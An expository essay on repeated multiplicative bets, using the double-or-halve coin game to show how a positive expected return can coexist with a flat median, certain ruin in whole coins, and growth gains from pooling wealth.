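# Ruin in repeated multiplicative bets: why a positive expected return can still bankrupt most players

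## The double-or-halve bet and the terms needed to follow it

The double-or-halve bet is a repeated gamble on a fair coin in which heads doubles the player's whole wealth and tails halves it. The expected return is 25% a round, the average of a 100% gain and a 50% loss. Steady interest at that rate would turn 100 coins into 931 in ten rounds. Yet if wealth comes in whole coins, or if each round costs a small fixed fee, every player who keeps playing will eventually lose everything with probability 1. The average wealth over all possible players still keeps rising, because a dwindling number of lucky players hold fortunes large enough to raise it.

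Repeating a bet with a favourable expected value is sound if the bets are a fixed size and the player can survive a bad run at the start, but not if the bets multiply wealth. Intuition suggests that it works in both cases, and at least one textbook has made the same mistake. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, the physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) quote a decision-theory text by Chernoff and Moses that advised readers to repeat any game with a favourable expected value, since their money was "bound to increase" eventually. How far this failure counts against expected value as a guide to choice is disputed, and a later section covers that dispute.

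The bet is a simple case of what physicists call a random multiplicative process, in which a quantity is repeatedly multiplied by random factors. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes* gives incomes, rainfall and crushed rock as examples. Each hammer blow splits a rock fragment, so a fragment's size after ten blows is the original size times ten fractions. The page also includes a student exercise with the factors 2 and 1/2 and refers readers to a tutorial by Redner (1990).

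### The rules

In all the versions of the bet considered here, the player stakes their entire wealth on every toss and neither borrows nor adds money from outside.

- With divisible wealth, any fraction of a coin counts. Halving turns 25 into 12.5, then 6.25, and there is no smallest amount.
- With whole coins, half of an odd number loses its odd half-coin. Halving turns 25 into 12, and it turns 1 into 0.
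- With a flat fee, the player pays a fixed number of coins after each toss, whatever the player's wealth. A fee of one coin turns 100 into 199 or 49. A player who cannot cover the fee hands over what remains and has zero.
- With a biased coin, heads comes up with some probability p other than 1/2. Wealth then grows on average by a factor of 2p + (1 − p)/2 a round, which exceeds 1 whenever p is above 1/3.

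The coin is fair unless the text gives another value of p.

### Two rounds from 100 coins

A player who starts with 100 coins and tosses twice faces four equally likely sequences. Rounding doesn't affect the results, because 100 and 50 are both even. It can first matter on a third straight halving, when 25 coins become 12 instead of 12.5.

| Tosses | Wealth after each toss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
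| Heads, heads | 200, then 400 | 1/4 |
| Heads, tails | 200, then 100 | 1/4 |
| Tails, heads | 50, then 100 | 1/4 |
| Tails, tails | 50, then 25 | 1/4 |

The expected value, or mean, is the average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Here it is (400 + 100 + 100 + 25)/4 = 156.25 coins, which is 100 multiplied by 1.25 twice. No player holds exactly 156.25 coins, and only one in four ends with more.

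The Dutch mathematician Huygens gave the rule behind this calculation in *Libellus de Ratiociniis in Ludo Aleae* (1657), the first published book on probability. The rule is that an equal chance of a or b is worth (a + b)/2. He proved it by constructing a fair game with the same prospects, and his construction fits a single round of the double-or-halve bet. Two players each put in 125 coins and agree that the winner of an even toss will give the loser 50. The loser leaves with 50 and the winner with 250 − 50 = 200. Each player has therefore paid 125, on fair terms, for an even chance of 200 or 50, which is what the bet offers someone with 100 coins. The proof needs a second player, and the two players' average is always 125 although neither leaves with that amount.

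The ensemble average is the average over many separate players at one moment. Suppose 4,000 people each start with 100 coins and each tosses a separate coin twice. About 1,000 of them will have 400 coins, 2,000 will have 100 and 1,000 will have 25. The total is close to 625,000 coins, so the ensemble average is about 156.25 coins per person. It gets closer to the expected value as more players join. After only two tosses, the luckiest quarter of the players holds about 64% of the coins.

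The median is the wealth of the player in the middle when all players line up from poorest to richest. After two rounds it is 100 coins, the amount everyone started with. Making the largest fortunes larger does not change it. If two heads in a row left a player with 4,000 coins instead of 400, the mean would rise to 1,056.25 coins, but the median would stay at 100.

### Logarithms, random walks and the typical growth rate

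Logarithms turn products into sums, which are easier to average. Doubling a player's divisible wealth adds 1 to its base-2 logarithm, and halving it subtracts 1. After any number of rounds, the logarithm is its starting value plus the number of doublings minus the number of halvings. The order of the tosses does not matter, so heads–tails and tails–heads both lead back to 100.

A running total like this one, made up of independent random steps, is called a random walk. With a fair coin, steps of +1 and −1 are equally likely, so the walk has no drift, meaning no tendency to move up or down, although it can still move far in either direction.

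The law of large numbers is the reason to follow the logarithm instead of the coins themselves. It is the theorem that the average of many independent draws from one distribution approaches the expected value of a single draw. Peters and Gell-Mann separate two ways of repeating a gamble, and the law applies differently to each. In additive repetition, the player wins 100 coins or loses 50 on every toss, regardless of current wealth. Every toss is a draw from the same distribution, so over a long run each player who can stay in the game gains about 25 coins a toss. The expected value therefore describes one player's future quite well.

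A player who starts the double-or-halve bet with 100 coins gains 100 or loses 50 on the first toss. On the second toss, a player who won the first stands to gain 200 or lose 100, and a player who lost it stands to gain 50 or lose 25. Because the distribution of gains in coins depends on the player's current wealth, the law of large numbers does not apply to them. It does apply to changes in the logarithm of wealth, which have the same distribution in every round.

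Their long-run average is the typical growth rate: the expected change in the logarithm of wealth per round, and also the rate at which one player's wealth grows over a very long run of play. (Peters and Gell-Mann call it the time-average growth rate.) In natural logarithms, for a coin with chance p of heads, it is

p ln 2 − (1 − p) ln 2 = (2p − 1) ln 2.

For a fair coin, the logarithm of a player's wealth changes by zero on average each round, while the logarithm of expected wealth grows by ln 1.25, or about 0.22. Peters and Gell-Mann describe wealth in such a bet as non-ergodic, a term from physics for a quantity whose average over many players differs from its average over time for one player.

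The two rates can have opposite signs. In Peters and Gell-Mann's example, a coin toss multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails. The expected return is 5% a round, but one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. The same happens in the double-or-halve bet when p is between 1/3 and 1/2. At p = 0.4, mean wealth rises by 10% a round, but a typical run of 100 tosses has 40 doublings and 60 halvings, which leaves about a millionth of the starting wealth.

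### Shrinking towards zero and reaching it

When wealth is divisible, no number of halvings brings it to zero. In *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024), which uses the 1.5-or-0.6 coin, a single player's wealth "approaches 0 almost surely" without ever reaching it.

In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006), the mathematician Edward Thorp assumes that capital can be divided without limit. A player who always stakes the same fraction of it, short of everything, then cannot be ruined in the ordinary sense of reaching zero. Thorp also calls a player "ruined" if, for any sum above zero, however small, the probability of holding no more than that sum approaches 1 as the bets continue.

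The fair double-or-halve bet with divisible wealth does not ruin its players even by that weaker standard. After many rounds, a player is about as likely to have more than the starting wealth as less. Thorp states that when the typical growth rate is exactly zero, a player's wealth keeps fluctuating forever, at times rising above any level, however high, and at times falling below any positive level, however low.

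Whole coins and fees change this because they allow a player's wealth to reach zero. Zero is an absorbing state, meaning that a player who reaches it never leaves, since doubling or halving zero still gives zero. In *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk*, Whelan (2025) writes such games as a table of the chances of moving from each level of wealth to every other, where the chance of staying at zero is 1. Seven tails in a row take a player from 100 whole coins to 50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 1 and then zero. The chance of this happening in the first seven tosses is 1 in 128. The section on whole coins explains why every player eventually reaches zero.

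Here, ruin means reaching that absorbing state or holding too little to place the smallest allowed bet. Certain ruin means ruin with probability 1 for a player who never stops. There is no limit on how long it can take, and survival is still logically possible. The mathematics magazine Plus points out that in a similar coin game, a player could in theory toss only heads, or go up and down forever without going broke. The combined probability of all such sequences is zero.

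Popular writing often uses "ruined" or "going broke" for both fates. Brown's finance-magazine column *Gambler's Ruin* starts with absorbing states, then adds that anyone who bets more than the Kelly amount "will eventually be ruined". (The Kelly amount, or Kelly fraction, is the share of wealth to stake for the highest typical growth rate.) Thorp's figures show that this claim is imprecise. For a coin that wins 53% of the time at even money, the Kelly fraction is 6%. A bettor who stakes 10% still grows rich, but more slowly than at 6%. Above about 12%, wealth does shrink, but it never reaches zero if it can be divided without limit.

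Thorp thinks the divisibility of money usually matters little in practice. He accepts that a minimum bet makes literal ruin possible, but calls its probability "negligible" when the minimum is small compared with the starting capital. That is reasonable for the Kelly bettors he has in mind, whose typical growth rate is positive and whose wealth tends to rise away from the minimum. In the fair double-or-halve bet, wealth has no such tendency to rise. A larger starting fortune only delays the fall to the last coin, so whether money has a smallest unit determines whether the player is eventually ruined.

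### The older problem of gambler's ruin

The study of players who run out of money is as old as probability theory and began with stakes of one unit. On 28 September 1656 Pierre de Carcavi, a friend of the mathematician Pierre de Fermat, wrote to Huygens about a problem that Blaise Pascal had put to Fermat. Richard Pulskamp translated the letter in *Correspondence of Huygens Regarding Games of Chance* (2009). Three dice are thrown repeatedly, and one player scores on a total of 11 and the other on a total of 14. A player who scores cancels one of the opponent's points if the opponent has any, and otherwise gains a point. The first to hold 12 points wins. An 11 can fall in 27 ways and a 14 in 15, a ratio of 9 to 5. Fermat put the odds between 1,156 and 1,157 to 1, and Pascal had an equivalent exact answer. Huygens replied on 12 October with a general rule, which here gives the odds as the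 ratio of 9 to the twelfth power to 5 to the twelfth power. According to Leiden University, the problem became the last of five exercises in Huygens's treatise and later acquired the name gambler's ruin. *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise* (Pulskamp, 2009) gives the modern form, in which each player starts with 12 tokens, the loser of each round hands one to the winner, and play ends when one player has none.

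In the version most textbooks now teach, a single gambler stakes one coin at a time against an opponent who never runs out of coins. Whelan shows that if the game is fair, a gambler with n coins reaches a target of T coins before going broke with probability n/T. The chance of reaching 400 coins from 100 is one in four, and it falls towards zero as the target rises, so a gambler who never stops is certain to lose everything. In a favourable game with a 50.5% chance of winning each coin, a gambler who starts with 100 has only a 13.5% chance of ever going broke.

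In the classical game, the number of coins follows a random walk, so a positive expected gain is an upward drift that can carry the gambler out of danger. In the double-or-halve bet, the logarithm of wealth follows the random walk, and it has no drift even though the expected return is 25% a round. The distance from ruin also grows much more slowly with wealth. A gambler in the classical game is 100 net losses from zero with 100 coins, and a million away with a million coins. A player of the double-or-halve bet in whole coins is at most seven net halvings from zero with 100 coins, and at most twenty with a million.

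## Wealth that can be divided without limit: a rising mean and a flat median

If wealth can be divided without limit, a player who starts with 100 coins and gets seven tails in a row still has 0.78 of a coin and can keep playing. Rounding and fees no longer affect the result, but we still need to explain why mean wealth grows by 25% a round while the median player's wealth does not grow.

Let S stand for the number of doublings minus the number of halvings. After n rounds, a player who started with W₀ coins holds

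W = W₀ × 2^S.

Someone with 53 heads and 47 tails in 100 rounds has S = 6, and so 64 times the starting wealth.

Each round multiplies wealth by 1.25 on average. Because the tosses are independent, the average of the product of the n multipliers equals the product of their averages, so mean wealth after n rounds is W₀ × 1.25^n.

With a fair coin, any surplus of doublings is as likely as an equal surplus of halvings, so when n is even the median player has S = 0 and holds W₀. When n is odd, no player holds exactly W₀, and the two middle outcomes are half the start and double the start. Ranking the players by S or by wealth gives the same order, so the median of S converts directly into median wealth. The mean of S does not convert into mean wealth in this way. A player at S = 10 has 1,024 times the start and a player at S = −10 has about a thousandth of it, so their fortunes average about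 512 times the start even though their values of S average zero.

One player's growth rate over n rounds, in natural logarithms, is (S/n) ln 2, where S is the number of wins minus the number of losses. S has a standard deviation of √n, so the growth rate has a standard deviation of ln 2/√n, which is 0.069 after 100 rounds and 0.0069 after 10,000. As n increases, the growth rate approaches the typical rate of zero. A formula from Clark University for the most probable product of random factors gives exactly 1 when the factors are 2 and 1/2 with equal chances, so the most common result equals the median.

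### Where 100 rounds leave the players

After 100 rounds, about 46% of players are ahead, 46% are behind and 8% are exactly level. Nobody is bankrupt, though a player who tossed 100 tails would need 100 straight heads to recover the loss.

Players' final wealth varies widely around the flat median. About 73% of players end with between 1/1,024 and 1,024 times their starting wealth. For players who began with 100 coins, that means between about a tenth of a coin and 102,400 coins. The spread widens with each round because the typical range of S grows as √n and wealth depends exponentially on S.

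The mean wealth after 100 rounds is 1.25^100, or about 4.9 billion, times the starting wealth. Fewer than one in two thousand players get the 67 or more heads needed to hold that much.

### Who holds the mean

Any particular sequence of H heads and T tails has probability (1/2)^n and leaves its player with 2^H × (1/2)^T times the start. Multiplying the two gives the sequence's contribution to the mean, and dividing by 1.25^n gives its share of the mean. The result is

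0.8^H × 0.2^T.

This is the probability of the same sequence from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. If someone picked a unit of money at random from the combined wealth of an enormous population of players, its owner's record would look like 100 tosses of this coin. Probabilists call this weighting by wealth an exponential change of measure. Kabluchko (2010), in *Limit laws for sums of independent random products*, uses it for a similar game in which heads multiplies the player's capital and tails leaves it unchanged.

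The 80% coin averages 80 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of 4. A fair coin averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The sequences that the two coins typically produce barely overlap, as the shares after 100 rounds show.

| Doublings in 100 rounds | Share of players | Share of mean wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or fewer | 98.2% | 0.0004% |
| 61 to 71 | 1.8% | 2% |
| 72 to 79 | about 6 in a million | 42% |
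| 80 or more | about 6 in 10 billion | 56% |

A player with exactly 80 heads has 2^60 times the starting wealth, or about 1.15 billion billion times. Luckier players each have more, but they are so rare that they add little to the mean. A player with 100 heads would have 2^100 times the starting wealth, yet that one sequence accounts for only about two parts in 10 billion of the mean.

The figure of 80% comes from a trade-off between rarity and size. As the fraction h of heads rises above one half, its probability falls exponentially with the number of rounds, while the resulting wealth rises exponentially. Their product is largest where h/(1 − h) = 4, or h = 0.8. *High-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) describes the same trade-off in physics, for the number of flat points on a random surface with many dimensions. Rare surfaces with exceptionally many flat points dominate the average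 but contribute nothing to the typical count.

The most extreme case uses the factors 0 and 2. Young (2009) points out in *Large deviations* that after N rounds, all but one of the 2^N equally likely sequences give zero. The remaining one gives 2^N, so the mean stays at 1. The double-or-halve bet with divisible wealth is milder, because its losers keep something and nearly half its players are ahead. But its mean depends on rare players in the same way.

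### How long a real group follows the expected value

An expected value of 4.9 billion times the start is of little use to a group too small to contain anyone with close to 80 heads. The size of group needed follows from the 80% coin. Take the sequences in which about 80% of the tosses are heads. The 80% coin nearly always produces one of them. The fair coin produces any given one less often, by a factor of

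(0.5/0.8)^(0.8n) × (0.5/0.2)^(0.2n) = e^(−0.193n).

So the chance that a player of the fair bet has such a record shrinks roughly as e^(−0.193n). In a group of N players the expected number with such a record is about N × e^(−0.193n), and it drops below one when

n = ln N / 0.193.

The players' average wealth follows the expected value for about 48 rounds with 10,000 players and 72 with a million. Multiplying the number of players by ten adds only 12 rounds. If all eight billion people on Earth played, the average would follow the expected value for about 118 rounds. Following it for 1,000 rounds would take about 10^84 players, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

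The logarithmic relationship between rounds and players already appeared in Redner's 1990 tutorial. According to Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, Redner argued that the number of players must grow exponentially with the number of rounds, because the chance of an unbroken run of gains shrinks exponentially. Taken literally for this coin, that argument gives 10,000 players only 13 rounds, after which the group probably no longer includes anyone who has thrown only heads. Their average stays close to the expected value for longer than that, because the mean depends on records with about 80% heads, which are far more common than perfect ones.

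Kabluchko (2009), in *Limiting Distributions for Sums of Independent Random Products*, proves the threshold for a general class of multiplicative processes, and credits earlier papers by Cranston and Molchanov and by Khorunzhiy with most of the results. If the number of players grows as e^(cn), where n is the number of rounds, the ratio of the group's total to its expected total approaches 1 if and only if c is above a critical value. For the double-or-halve bet, that value is 0.6 ln 2 − ln 1.25, which is again 0.193. At the critical value, the ratio tends to one half. Below it, the total grows at the same exponential rate as the largest single fortune.

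Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) reached the same number in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, where they asked how many random draws the method needs. Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution from draws made under another, weighting each draw to correct for the mismatch. If a fair coin supplies the draws and the 80% coin is the target, the weight on a draw with H heads and T tails is 1.6^H × 0.4^T, which is exactly one player's wealth divided by expected wealth. The average weight, which should be 1, is therefore the average wealth of a group of players as a fraction of the expected value. For coins, they found that the method needs about e^(0.193n) draws, with a correction in the exponent of order √n.

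At 48 rounds, the correction amounts to a factor of nearly 50 in the number of players. The group's average therefore falls below the expected value gradually, and round 48 is in the middle of that decline. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the theorem is more precise than its threshold alone, since it also bounds the error for samples any given factor above or below that threshold. At round 48, half of the expected value comes from players with 39 or more doublings, and a group of 10,000 has only about a 7% chance of including at least one such player. In the other 93% of cases, the group's average will usually be less than half the expected value.

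Error bars become unreliable before the average does. With 10,000 players, the usual standard error of the average is as large as the expected value by round 30. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the variance is too strict a test, because the average often stays close to the expected value after the standard error has become enormous. They also warn that estimating the variance from the sample is unreliable for this purpose. A sample that lacks the rare winners gives too low an estimate of both the spread and the mean. The errors stop following a bell curve even sooner. Kabluchko's second critical value, 0.469 for this coin, implies that they follow one for about 20 rounds with 10,000 players and 29 with a million, again to leading order.

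After 100 rounds, the luckiest of 10,000 players typically has about 69 doublings and holds some 275 billion times the starting stake. That fortune adds 27 million to the group's average, less than 1% of the expected value of 4.9 billion. The other players' holdings are far too small to make up the difference.

Peters and Klein studied such averages in the very long run using geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of stock prices and populations, in which wealth changes by a small random percentage at every instant. The mean grows at rate μ, and the typical player's wealth grows at rate μ − σ²/2, where σ is the size of the fluctuations. The fair double-or-halve bet resembles the borderline case in which μ equals σ²/2. In the example that Peters and Klein plotted, μ is 0.05 and σ² is 0.2, so the mean grows at 5% per unit of time while the typical player's wealth shrinks at 5%.

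They proved that the average wealth of any fixed number of players ends up growing at the typical rate, however large that number is. An average cannot exceed its largest member, and the luckiest of N players is ahead of the typical player only because of a random walk. The logarithm of that lead grows only about as fast as the square root of time, so it vanishes when divided by time. The average also cannot fall below its smallest member, which gives the matching lower bound. The growth rate is μ if the number of players is taken to infinity before time, and μ − σ²/2 if time is taken to infinity first. For the double-or-halve bet, the growth rate of the average of even a million players therefore falls to zero in the long run. The average can keep rising, but by a smaller and smaller percentage per round.

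Peters and Klein also concluded that the average departs from the expected value earlier than Redner's estimate implies. This is partly because they measured when the average was off by a fixed amount, such as one starting fortune, which becomes a trivial percentage of the expected value as that value grows. In the double-or-halve bet with 10,000 players, the standard error passes one starting fortune between the 12th and 13th rounds. By then the expected value is more than 14 starting fortunes, so the error is only around 7%. Measured as a percentage, the average stays close to the expected value for a good while longer. By either measure, the time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of players. *Ergodicity breaking in wealth dynamics* (2021), which adds redistribution between players to the same model, calls a similar crossover the "critical self-averaging time".

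### Sharing after every round

So far the players' wealth has been averaged only on paper, but they can also share it. Suppose two players start with 100 coins each, toss separate coins, then pool their wealth and split it equally before the next round. If both toss heads, each has 200. If both toss tails, each has 50. If the tosses differ, one has 200 and the other 50, so each has 125 after sharing.

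The differing case makes pooling pay. It comes up half the time and multiplies each partner's wealth by 1.25. Two heads and two tails come up a quarter of the time each and cancel out in the long run, since one doubles wealth and the other halves it. The typical growth rate is therefore

½ × ln 1.25 = 0.112,

or 11.8% a round. Playing alone, each partner would have a typical growth rate of zero.

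The typical growth rate rises with group size, with diminishing returns. It is 16.4% a round for three members, 18.7% for four, 22.6% for ten and 24.8% for a hundred. It approaches 25%, the growth rate of the mean, but no finite group with independent coins reaches it. Smaller stakes can also raise the typical growth rate, as a later section explains.

Expected wealth after n rounds is 1.25^n times the start, with or without pooling, but pooling raises the amount an ordinary player typically ends up with. After 100 rounds, each member of a pool of 10,000 would typically have within about 6% of 4.9 billion times the start. If the same 10,000 people played separately, their average wealth would usually be less than 1% of that figure. Nearly all the wealth in the separate group soon belongs to a handful of players, so the group's average wealth then depends on a handful of coins. When players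 share after every round, the average continues to depend on all 10,000 coins.

Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, propose this effect as an explanation of cooperation in nature. Giving resources to a worse-off partner looks like a sacrifice, and standard theories assume that the recipient gains more than the donor loses and that the surplus finds its way back to the donor. Peters and Adamou ask where the surplus comes from. They model living things as quantities of biomass that follow geometric Brownian motion, and let N of them pool and share equally after each small step. Sharing divides the size of the fluctuations by √N, so the typical growth rate rises from μ − σ²/2 to

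μ − σ²/(2N).

Organisms that share will therefore outgrow otherwise identical organisms that do not, even if sharing brings no division of labour or new abilities. The main intended case is the step from single cells to pairs and clusters of cells, when specialised functions probably did not yet exist. The formula assumes small fluctuations. The double-or-halve coin has very large ones, so its exact figures come from averaging logarithms as above, but the effect is in the same direction.

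Equal sharing can benefit even a member with better prospects. Peters and Adamou derive the condition under which a fast grower gains by sharing with a slow one, and the coin game gives a simple version of it. A player whose coin lands heads 60% of the time has a typical growth rate of 14.9% a round alone and 19.8% when sharing equally with someone who has a fair coin. The stronger player gains as long as the better coin lands heads less than about 66% of the time.

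The argument is more convincing about which groups grow than about why their members stay. If one partner ends a round with 200 coins and the other with 50, the lucky one must give up 75. A player who judges by expected value should leave with the 200, as Peters and Adamou acknowledge. A player who judges by typical growth gains from staying only after five more rounds. Playing alone keeps the median at 200, while the 125 coins left after sharing typically grow by 11.8% a round. A lucky player who can find a new partner with equal wealth has a reason to leave by either standard. Peters and Adamou avoid the problem by assuming a mutation that forces partners to share, such as one that produces a common cell membrane. They also assume that sharing is free, and note that the costs of a real system of redistribution could cancel the gain.

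Yaari and Solomon had argued earlier, in *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (2008), that cooperation arises more naturally when random changes multiply resources than when they add to them. They wrote that with additive changes, cooperation needs special conditions such as reward, punishment or reciprocity. A Royal Society journal later published a version of the Peters and Adamou argument as *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle* (2022).

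Other follow-up work has mostly extended the mathematics. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) applies pooling to networks, and warns that the underlying model fits poorly where growth is additive or where space and resources are limited. *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019) lets members differ in growth and risk. Whether evolution favours cooperation then depends on the shape of the network and the traits of the individuals. Neither paper tests the theory on real groups. The closest real case may be the Maasai herders of East Africa, and *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* cites two papers about them from the journal *Human Ecology*. One is a computer model of how a Maasai gift-giving system affects herd survival. The other reports that transfers based on need do better than strict account-keeping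 in volatile conditions. Both studies concern herd survival under risk, which fits the theory, but neither isolates its central prediction that sharing raises the long-run growth rate.

### When every member faces the same coin

Pooling helps only in rounds when members get different results. If one toss decides the outcome for everyone, all members double or halve together, leaving no differences to even out. A pool of a million players then has the same typical growth rate as one player, which is zero for the fair bet.

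Cases in between are easy to work out for two players. Let ρ be the correlation between their coins, so that ρ = 1 means the coins always agree, ρ = 0 means they are independent and ρ = −1 means they always differ. The coins differ in a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of rounds, and only those rounds add to long-run growth. The typical growth rate is

((1 − ρ)/2) × ln 1.25.

When the coins have a correlation of 0.5, the growth rate is 5.7% a round, less than half the rate with independent coins. At a correlation of −1, it is the full 25%, with no risk. This last case resembles the two-player game in Huygens's proof.

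Adding members does not remove a risk they all share. Suppose that in one round out of five a single toss settles the outcome for the whole group, and in the other four each member tosses separately. The shared rounds contribute nothing to typical growth, so even an infinitely large pool grows at a typical rate of only 19.5% a round. Peters and Adamou find a similar limit in their model. When every pair of members has correlation ρ, the group's typical growth rate approaches μ − σ²ρ/2 as members are added.

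They expect such correlation to be common, because organisms that cooperate often live close together and face the same conditions. The same goes for farmers in one valley who pool their harvests. Pooling protects them well against hail that strikes one field at a time, but hardly at all against a drought that hits every field in the same year.

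## Whole coins: why rounding down makes ruin certain

A player with 100 whole coins reaches zero once halvings outnumber doublings by seven. With fair coin flips, this is certain to happen eventually. The proof is short in binary notation.

### Counting binary digits

Binary numbers use only the digits 0 and 1, and each place is worth twice the place to its right. One hundred is 64 + 32 + 4, so its binary form is 1100100. Doubling a number appends a 0, as multiplying by ten does in ordinary notation. Halving and rounding down deletes the last digit. The rounding loses half a coin if that digit is 1, because the number was odd, and nothing if it is 0.

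| Coins | In binary | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1100100 | 7 |
| 50 | 110010 | 6 |
| 25 | 11001 | 5 |
| 12 | 1100 | 4 |
| 6 | 110 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | (none) | 0 |

Each toss changes the number of binary digits by one, up on heads and down on tails, so the digit count is a fair random walk that starts at seven and stops at zero. Rounding affects how many coins the player has but doesn't affect the digit count. For example, a player who falls from 100 coins to 12 and then wins three times has 96 coins, because the deleted digits come back as zeros, but 96 has seven digits, like 100.

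Let x be the chance that a player with one digit ever gets down to none. Half the time it happens on the next toss. Otherwise the player has two digits and must lose first one and then the other. The walk behaves the same way at every level, so each of those losses also has chance x, and

x = 1/2 + x²/2.

This rearranges to (x − 1)² = 0, whose only solution is x = 1. To be ruined, a player with seven digits must lose a digit seven times, which has probability x⁷ = 1. The argument comes from *Simple Random Walk* (Border, 2021), Caltech teaching notes that follow William Feller's textbook.

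### How quickly players go broke

The reflection principle, a counting trick, gives the share of players still in the game after n rounds. To use it, we let the digit count pass through zero and continue. Some paths that start at 7 touch zero and still end above it. Flipping only the part of such a path before its first touch gives a path that starts at −7 and ends in the same place. Every path from −7 to a positive number has to cross zero, so flipping matches these paths one to one with the paths from 7 that touch zero and end above it.

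The number of paths that survive is therefore the number from 7 that end above zero, minus the number from −7 that end above zero. With S again standing for doublings minus halvings in n unrestricted tosses, the chance of survival is

P(S > −7) − P(S > 7) = P(−7 < S ≤ 7).

After 100 rounds S must be even, so the condition means 47 to 53 heads. A fair coin gives that 51.6% of the time, so 48.4% of players have gone broke. There are as many survivors as players who throw 47 to 53 heads, though the two groups are not the same people.

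| Rounds played | Broke, from 1 coin | Broke, from 100 coins | Broke, from 1,000,000 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.0% | 48.4% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 82.5% | 52.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.2% | 94.4% | 84.1% |

Half of the players who start with 100 coins are broke by round 107. Starting with a million coins moves that halfway point only to about round 880. The halfway point rises roughly with the square of the number of binary digits in the starting amount, which is 7 for 100 coins and 20 for a million.

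If wealth were divisible, 24.2% of players would hold less than one coin at round 100. Exactly twice as many are broke when coins are whole. Half of those broke players would have recovered to more than one coin by round 100 if fractions had counted, but rounding had already taken them to zero.

Border also gives the chance of going broke on round n. Starting from 100 coins, it is 7/n times the chance that n tosses contain exactly seven more tails than heads. It is 1 in 128 on round 7 and peaks at just under 2% on rounds 15 and 17. After that it falls in proportion to n^(−3/2), which is slow enough to make the average length of a game infinite.

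For large n, the chance of surviving n rounds is about 5.6/√n, so cutting the number of survivors by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds. The expected length of the game is the sum of these survival chances over all rounds, and a sum of terms like 1/√n grows without limit. Ruin is therefore certain, but the expected time to ruin is infinite. UC Davis' *First Passage of a One-Dimensional Random Walker* proves the same for a walker who starts one step from the target, and notes that the average of recorded times grows as more walks are included. Players who start with 100 coins and stop after at most 10,000 rounds play about 1,070 rounds on average. With a limit of a million rounds, the average is about 11,100.

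### A bet that is never unfavourable

With a fair coin, rounding down never makes the expected return negative. A player with an even number of coins W moves to 2W or W/2, so expected wealth after the next round is 1.25W. If W is odd, tails leaves (W − 1)/2, and expected wealth is 1.25W − 0.25. The expected return is 24.7% at 99 coins and 16.7% at three. At one coin, the player ends up with two coins or none, so the expected return is zero.

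Over many rounds, the lost quarter-coins barely add up. Nearly all of the mean belongs to players whose records look like tosses of the 80% coin from the previous section, and that coin seldom falls behind. A player with 100 coins first loses something to rounding when tails lead by three, and the 80% coin has only a 1 in 64 chance of ever being that far behind. Its chance of ever being seven behind is 1 in 16,384. Weighting the losses by these chances gives a long-run mean of about

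99.93 × 1.25^n coins,

compared with 100 × 1.25^n for divisible wealth. Rounding down ruins every player and takes less than a tenth of 1% off the mean.

### The limit of the means and the mean of the limit

The mean wealth over all players at round n grows to infinity as n increases. But with probability 1 every player's wealth eventually reaches zero and stays there, so the mean of their limiting wealth is zero.

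Mean wealth can keep growing even though every player eventually goes broke. In any round, it equals the share of players still in the game multiplied by their average wealth. After n rounds, that share has shrunk roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but the survivors' average wealth grows by about 25% a round, so the product keeps growing. After 10,000 rounds, the surviving 5.6% have a median fortune of around 10^35 coins, and mean wealth across all players has 972 digits. Each of those survivors will eventually go broke, but in any later round the few who remain are rich enough to make the mean larger still.

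*Convergence theorems for expectations* (UC Santa Cruz, 2017) lists the standard conditions under which the two calculations must agree. Monotone convergence requires that wealth never fall, but here it can. Dominated convergence requires a single quantity with a finite mean that is at least as large as the player's wealth in every round. The smallest candidate is the largest fortune the player ever holds, and its mean is infinite. By the fair-game rule for gambler's ruin, a player who starts with seven binary digits has a 7/m chance of reaching m digits before going broke. The chance of ever holding more than a million coins, which takes 21 digits, is therefore one in three. Each further digit doubles the fortune but reduces the chance only slightly.

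A third result, Fatou's lemma, is that for any sequence of non-negative amounts, the mean of the limit cannot exceed the limit of the means. Average wealth can therefore be lost in the limit, as it is here, but not gained.

The mean's growth also depends on the bank being able to pay any sum. Suppose the bank caps each player's wealth at a million coins. Mean wealth may still rise at first, but because wealth is now bounded and ruin is certain, the dominated convergence theorem implies that the mean eventually tends to zero.

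### Coins that are not fair

For a coin with chance p of heads, Border's equation becomes

x = (1 − p) + p x²,

which has the solutions 1 and (1 − p)/p. When p is at most 1/2, the answer is 1 and ruin is certain. When p is above 1/2, the digit count drifts upwards. By the law of large numbers it eventually leaves every low level for good, which it could not do if each digit were certain to go. The answer is then (1 − p)/p, and the chance of ruin is that number raised to the power of the player's digit count.

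| Chance of heads | Expected return, divisible wealth | Ruin from 100 coins | Ruin from 1,000,000 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0% | certain | certain |
| 0.40 | 10% | certain | certain |
| 0.50 | 25% | certain | certain |
| 0.51 | 26.5% | 75.6% | 44.9% |
| 0.55 | 32.5% | 24.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 5.9% | 0.03% |

For every p above 1/3 and up to 1/2, the bet has a positive expected return if wealth is divisible, but ruin is certain if wealth is held in whole coins. Rounding matters most at exactly 1/2, where a divisible fortune would always eventually recover from its losses. Below 1/2, a divisible fortune shrinks towards zero anyway. Above 1/2, rounding adds some risk of ruin to a bet that would otherwise make every persistent player rich.

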